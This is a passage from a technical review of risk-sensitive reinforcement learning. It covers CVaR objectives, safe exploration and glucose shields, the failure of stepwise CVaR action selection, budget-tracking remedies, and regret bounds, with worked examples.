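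This restriction fits the medical examples poorly, since too much insulin can kill. A hospital could let the program make its mistakes in a simulator, but simulated episodes are easy to generate, so learning from few of them matters less. Learning quickly matters most where no good simulator exists, and there the program would make its mistakes on real patients. The method fits best where experience is hard to get but mistakes are tolerable, as with many machines or perhaps tutoring software.

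Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their theoretical work. They describe finding a policy with a high CVaR as the "easier task" and aim instead for low regret, which also counts the shortfall during learning. Their claim that this guarantees safe exploration is too strong, because regret is a total, and a program can keep it low and still have one disastrous episode.

### What safe exploration requires

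Methods for safe exploration restrict what the program may do while it learns. One common approach starts from actions known to be safe and assumes that similar actions have similar effects. If a dose of 4 units has worked well and the outcome can change only so much per unit, the program can work out that 4.5 units is also safe, try it, and expand from there. It never tries a dose it can't show to be safe in this way, even if that dose would be the best. This reasoning depends entirely on the assumption that similar actions have similar effects, which would be hard to defend in the HIV simulator, where a single wrong decision can destabilize the patient.

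Other methods block an action that is about to break a safety limit, or stop the episode and reset it. According to McCarthy and colleagues, these methods also need strong assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the MDP or access to a policy or set of actions known to be safe. They can also make exploration too conservative, especially in complex environments.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) gives a recent example of blocking in diabetes treatment. Kwon and colleagues built a "shield" that forecasts a patient's glucose for each dose a policy might give. It penalizes doses that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL, leaving a margin above the clinical limit of 70. Below 60 it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. They proved that if the forecast is too high by more than this margin at most, say, 5% of the time, a dose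 that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 at least 95% of the time over the forecast period. In practice the shield makes risky doses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

They applied the shield to policies that had finished training, because those policies weren't reliably safe either. They trained eight algorithms with safety constraints on one virtual patient per group and tested them on nine others. Seven of the eight lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in the healthy glucose range on the new patients, and the eighth did badly on all patients. For type 1 patients, the shield changed time in range by −0.2 to +8.1 points, depending on the algorithm. Keramati and Brunskill's experiments can't show whether a learned policy fails on new patients, because the two researchers carried over only the settings, not the learned policies.

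A shield could in principle also protect patients while an optimistic program learns, by ruling out doses that look dangerous and letting the program explore the rest. Brunskill's slides list combining safe exploration with fast learning as an open direction. But the shield needs a good forecast before learning starts. Kwon and colleagues trained theirs on 15 days of simulated data for each age group, collected by a policy that had already been trained. Fast learning is valuable when no such data or simulator exists, but then there is little to build a shield from.

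## Whether the method finds the best CVaR policy, and what has been proved since

Keramati and colleagues want a policy with a high static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole episode's return, measured from the start. But their algorithm chooses each action by the CVaR of the future return, without taking into account the reward already collected. The policy with the best static CVaR may need to depend on that reward.

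Suppose an episode begins with a reward of 0 or 10, with equal odds. Either way, the program reaches the same state and chooses between a safe 5 and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal odds. At α = 0.5, the four possible policies give:

| After a 0 | After a 10 | Possible returns | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 5 or 15 | 5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 10, 12 or 22 | 5 |
| Safe | Gamble | 5 (half the time), 10 or 22 | 5 |
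| Gamble | Safe | 0, 12 or 15 (half the time) | 6 |

The best policy gambles only after a first reward of 0. An episode that starts with 0 will be in the worst half anyway, so only its average return matters, and the gamble has the higher average. After a first reward of 10, a lost gamble would add a new bad outcome to the worst half. A policy that ignores the first reward gets a CVaR of 5, even if it chooses at random.

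In their first footnote, Keramati and Brunskill note that the best policy can depend on the rewards collected so far, but say that for simplicity they look for a stationary policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state. They concede that such a policy can be suboptimal, but say that it "typically" still achieves a high CVaR, as in their experiments.

Another way to avoid the need for memory is to change the goal to dynamic CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step:

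$$D(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R+\gamma\,D(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduced risk measures of this kind and derived equations for finding the best policy step by step. For dynamic CVaR, some stationary policy is always optimal, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. With α = 0.25 and two random steps, it can be the average over the worst quarter of the worst quarter, or a sixteenth of all outcomes. In other problems, dynamic CVaR is more optimistic than the CVaR of the whole episode.

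### How the stepwise rule goes wrong

The limitation in the footnote applies only to policies with memory. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proved that taking the action with the best CVaR at each step can miss the best static-CVaR policy even when that policy needs no memory, which is a more serious problem. They name Keramati and colleagues' paper among those that use this rule.

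One of Lim and Malik's examples has two draws. With probability 0.6, the first gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise it gives 0, and the program chooses between a certain reward of 0.01 and a second draw that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. (They use symbols in place of these numbers.) Let α = 0.25.

Viewed from the second state, the second draw gives 0 with probability 0.4, so its worst quarter of outcomes is all zeros and its CVaR is 0. The stepwise rule therefore takes the guaranteed 0.01. Over the whole episode, the return is then 0.01 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, so the CVaR is 0.01.

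If the program always takes the second draw, the episode has a return of 0 only when both draws fail, which happens with probability 0.16. The worst quarter of outcomes consists of that 0.16 and another 0.09 with a return of 1, so the CVaR is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The better policy is stationary, but the rule does not find it.

More data doesn't help. The program tries the second draw, which is the right action, while that draw has had few trials, because the optimism operator leaves out some of its zeros. With c = 0.5 and accurate estimates, the program switches to the sure 0.01 after about 11 trials and stays there. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the evaluation of a given policy.

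Lim and Malik show that the rule can also fail to optimize dynamic CVaR. In a variant, the program must choose at the start between the sure 0.01 and both draws. The rule chooses the draws because the CVaR of their total is 0.36. But their dynamic CVaR is 0, so the sure 0.01 is better by that measure.

The machine task could hardly have revealed this flaw, because almost nothing random happens before its last choice. The total cost of keeping the machine until then has a standard deviation of about 0.5 or 0.05, depending on how one reads the paper's notation. Because that total is nearly constant, it shifts all the returns by almost the same amount, so the choice with the best CVaR from the last state is also the best from the start. In the HIV and diabetes simulators, chance acts throughout the episode, and the rule could lead to a worse policy. The paper doesn't give the best possible CVaR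 for those tasks, so its learning curves can't show how much worse.

Lim and Malik's experiments suggest the damage can be substantial. In one task, a program makes three successive choices between a reward that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and one that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The rewards are independent, so their risks partly cancel, and the riskier reward is the best choice at every step once α exceeds about 0.63. The stepwise rule evaluates the last choice on its own, so it selects the safer reward there until α is above 0.8.

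Lim and Malik also trained programs on the Atari game Asterix at α = 0.25. After 30 million steps, programs trained with the stepwise rule had both a lower average and a lower CVaR than those trained to maximize the average. This was one game with three training runs, and they warn that longer training might change the result. Their comparisons also used the rule without Keramati and Brunskill's optimism.

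### Keeping track of a budget

The standard remedy is older than the paper. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* how to turn the problem into an ordinary MDP with a larger state. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR.) Once the target ν in the CVaR formula is fixed, the best policy is the one with the smallest average shortfall below it, and ordinary methods can minimize an average. The program subtracts each reward from the target and includes what remains in the state. It then repeats this for other targets and keeps the policy with the best CVaR.

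With a target of 12 in the first example, the remaining budget after a reward of 0 is 12. The safe choice leaves a shortfall of 7 and the gamble leaves 6 on average, so the program gambles. After a reward of 10, the remaining budget is 2. The safe choice leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves 1 on average, so the program takes the safe choice. The average shortfall over both starts is 3, so the CVaR is 12 − 3/0.5 = 6, the best possible.

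*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* says that the program becomes more cautious after good luck, whereas Lim and Malik say that it can take more risk after collecting a lot. Both can be right. A program that is close to its target has reason to be cautious, as in the example, because a gamble could leave it short. Once it has passed the target, it can take any risk without falling short, provided rewards can't be negative.

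Lim and Malik worried that a program would have to experience the same event under many budgets. Their modified method therefore learns only one return distribution for each state and action, and uses the budget only to choose between actions. It picks the first action by CVaR and sets the budget to the α-quantile of that action's returns. After each reward it updates the budget, then takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall. Its learning updates choose the next action in the same way. In the two-draw example the right budget is 1. At that budget the expected shortfall is 0.4 for the second draw and 0.99 for the sure payment, so the program now takes the draw.

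They proved that this works if the program already has the right distributions, and if the best policy is unique and needs no memory. Under a further condition, the right distributions do not change when the program updates them. It is an open question whether the program will reach them from any starting point, although it did reach them in their simple tests.

The two-draw example shows why this is hard to prove. If the program first learns to take the sure 0.01, the 0.25-quantile of its returns is 0.01, so that becomes its budget. With a budget this low, the sure payment leaves no shortfall and the draw leaves a shortfall of 0.004, so the program still prefers the wrong choice. Searching over all possible budgets would avoid this problem, but repeatedly resetting the budget from the current policy may not.

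*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends budget tracking to spectral risk measures. Its method alternates between improving the policy for a fixed objective and updating that objective from the new returns. Moghimi and Ku prove that the result never gets worse from one round to the next, which is weaker than proving that it reaches the best policy.

Bäuerle and Ott's version gives the program no feedback until the end of the episode, and in problems without a fixed end, the usual updates can settle on a value of zero everywhere. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. A reward counts only up to the remaining budget, so with a budget of 2, a reward of 5 counts as 2. The authors proved that their updates converge from any bounded starting estimate, and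 one training run covers all risk levels. A program must still round the budget to a grid, which adds some error.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also adds the accumulated cost to the state. Another popular approach tracks a changing risk level instead of a budget, but Hau and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this approach can miss the best policy no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

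### Guarantees on the speed of learning

Finding the best policy eventually is a weak guarantee for a method that is supposed to learn quickly. Theorists usually measure speed by regret, the total shortfall in CVaR over K episodes of learning:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}^*_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi_k)\big)$$

Here π_k is the policy in episode k and CVaR* is the best possible CVaR. If regret grows like √K, the average shortfall per episode falls toward zero. In the two-draw example, a program that has settled on the sure payment falls short of CVaR* by 0.35 in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

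Keramati and Brunskill's group first studied regret in bandit problems, where Lim and Malik's objection doesn't arise because there is only one choice. In 2019, Tamkin and colleagues proved regret bounds for their shifted-CDF method and for one that adds a bonus to the estimated CVaR. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound for the CDF method grows like 1/α, which is worse than necessary, though they think the method may work better in practice when α isn't close to zero. The bound for the bonus method has the best possible dependence on α, but its proof requires rewards to have continuous distributions.

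Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret that shows the best possible dependence on α is 1/√α. For example, consider two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0, when α = 0.01. If the first fails 1% of the time, its CVaR is 0, because its worst 1% of outcomes are all failures. If the second fails 0.9% of the time, its CVaR is 0.1. The failure rates differ by only 0.001, so detecting this difference of 0.1 in CVaR takes on the order of 10,000 trials. In general, telling apart two actions whose CVaRs differ by Δ takes about 1/(αΔ²) trials. With A actions, this leads to regret of order √(AK/α). For MDPs with S states, the bound becomes √(SAK/α), because an MDP shaped like a branching tree, with rewards only at the end, is in effect one very large bandit problem.

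In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani and colleagues proved the first upper bound on regret for CVaR in MDPs. Before each episode, their algorithm estimates the MDP from its data and makes the estimate optimistic in two ways. It shifts the CDF of each immediate reward down, much as Keramati and colleagues shift the CDF of the return, and it moves some transition probability to an imaginary state that always gives the maximum reward. It then plans the best policy for this optimistic MDP, keeping track of the reward collected so far, and follows that policy for one episode. Because the planner optimizes static CVaR, the algorithm doesn't fail on the two-draw example. The regret bound contains a factor of 1/α.

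Wang and colleagues reduced the dependence on the number of states and the episode length H. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, tracks the budget and subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall so rarely tried actions look better. They matched their own lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only if every policy's return has a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some positive level. They needed this condition to show that the program's target is close to the true α-quantile.

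Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition from the main term without changing the algorithm. The proof relies on the program always being able to choose a target of 0, which has no shortfall and gives an estimated CVaR of 0. If the program chooses another target, the estimated average shortfall there must be at most α, or the estimated CVaR would be negative. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed its average and is therefore at most α plus an estimation error. This is enough for the sharper bound, so the program doesn't have to locate the quantile.

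With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the results are:

| Result | Needs continuous returns? | Regret | Factor from α at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | No | √(S³AHK)/α | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, general case | No | √(SAK)/α | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, sharper case | Yes | √(SAK/α) | 10 |
| Chen | No | √(SAK/α) | 10 |
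| Lower bound | – | √(SAK/α) | 10 |

A bound ten times smaller guarantees the same average shortfall after a hundredth as many episodes, because the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes.

These guarantees are still far from practice. All of them assume a finite number of states, which excludes the two medical simulators. The guarantees from Wang and colleagues and from Chen also assume that the program knows the reward distributions and has to learn only the transitions. In the machine task, the transitions aren't random and the program has to learn only the costs, so this assumption would leave almost nothing to learn.

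The smaller terms in Chen's bound still grow like 1/α. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the main term dominates only once the number of episodes K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. This takes about 16 billion episodes for a problem the size of the machine task, with 25 states, 2 actions, 25 steps and α = 0.25. With the constants included and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 7 trillion episodes. The algorithm may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

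### Is finding a good policy easier, and is low regret safe?

Wang and colleagues are right that finding a policy with a high CVaR is easier than keeping regret low. A program with low regret must have used good policies in most episodes, so picking the policy from a random episode usually gives a good one. But a program can find a good policy without keeping regret low. Keramati and Brunskill's method has no guarantee even for the easier task, and it fails at that task in the two-draw example.

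Wang and colleagues suggest making the conversion by mixing all the policies equally, but with CVaR the result depends on how the mixing is done. Suppose one policy always returns 0.36, and another returns 0 with probability 0.16 and 1 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0.36 at α = 0.25. If a program chooses between them with equal probability before every episode, the CVaR of the mixture is only about 0.24, because the worst quarter of outcomes includes low returns from both. The program should instead draw one policy at random and use it for every episode.

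Low regret also doesn't make exploration safe. Even the best policy, which has zero regret, has some bad episodes, and the bounds allow many bad policies early on. With 25 states, 2 actions, α = 0.25 and 10,000 episodes, √(SAK/α) is about 1,400, even without the constants. A program could use the worst possible policy for the first 1,400 episodes and stay within that limit.
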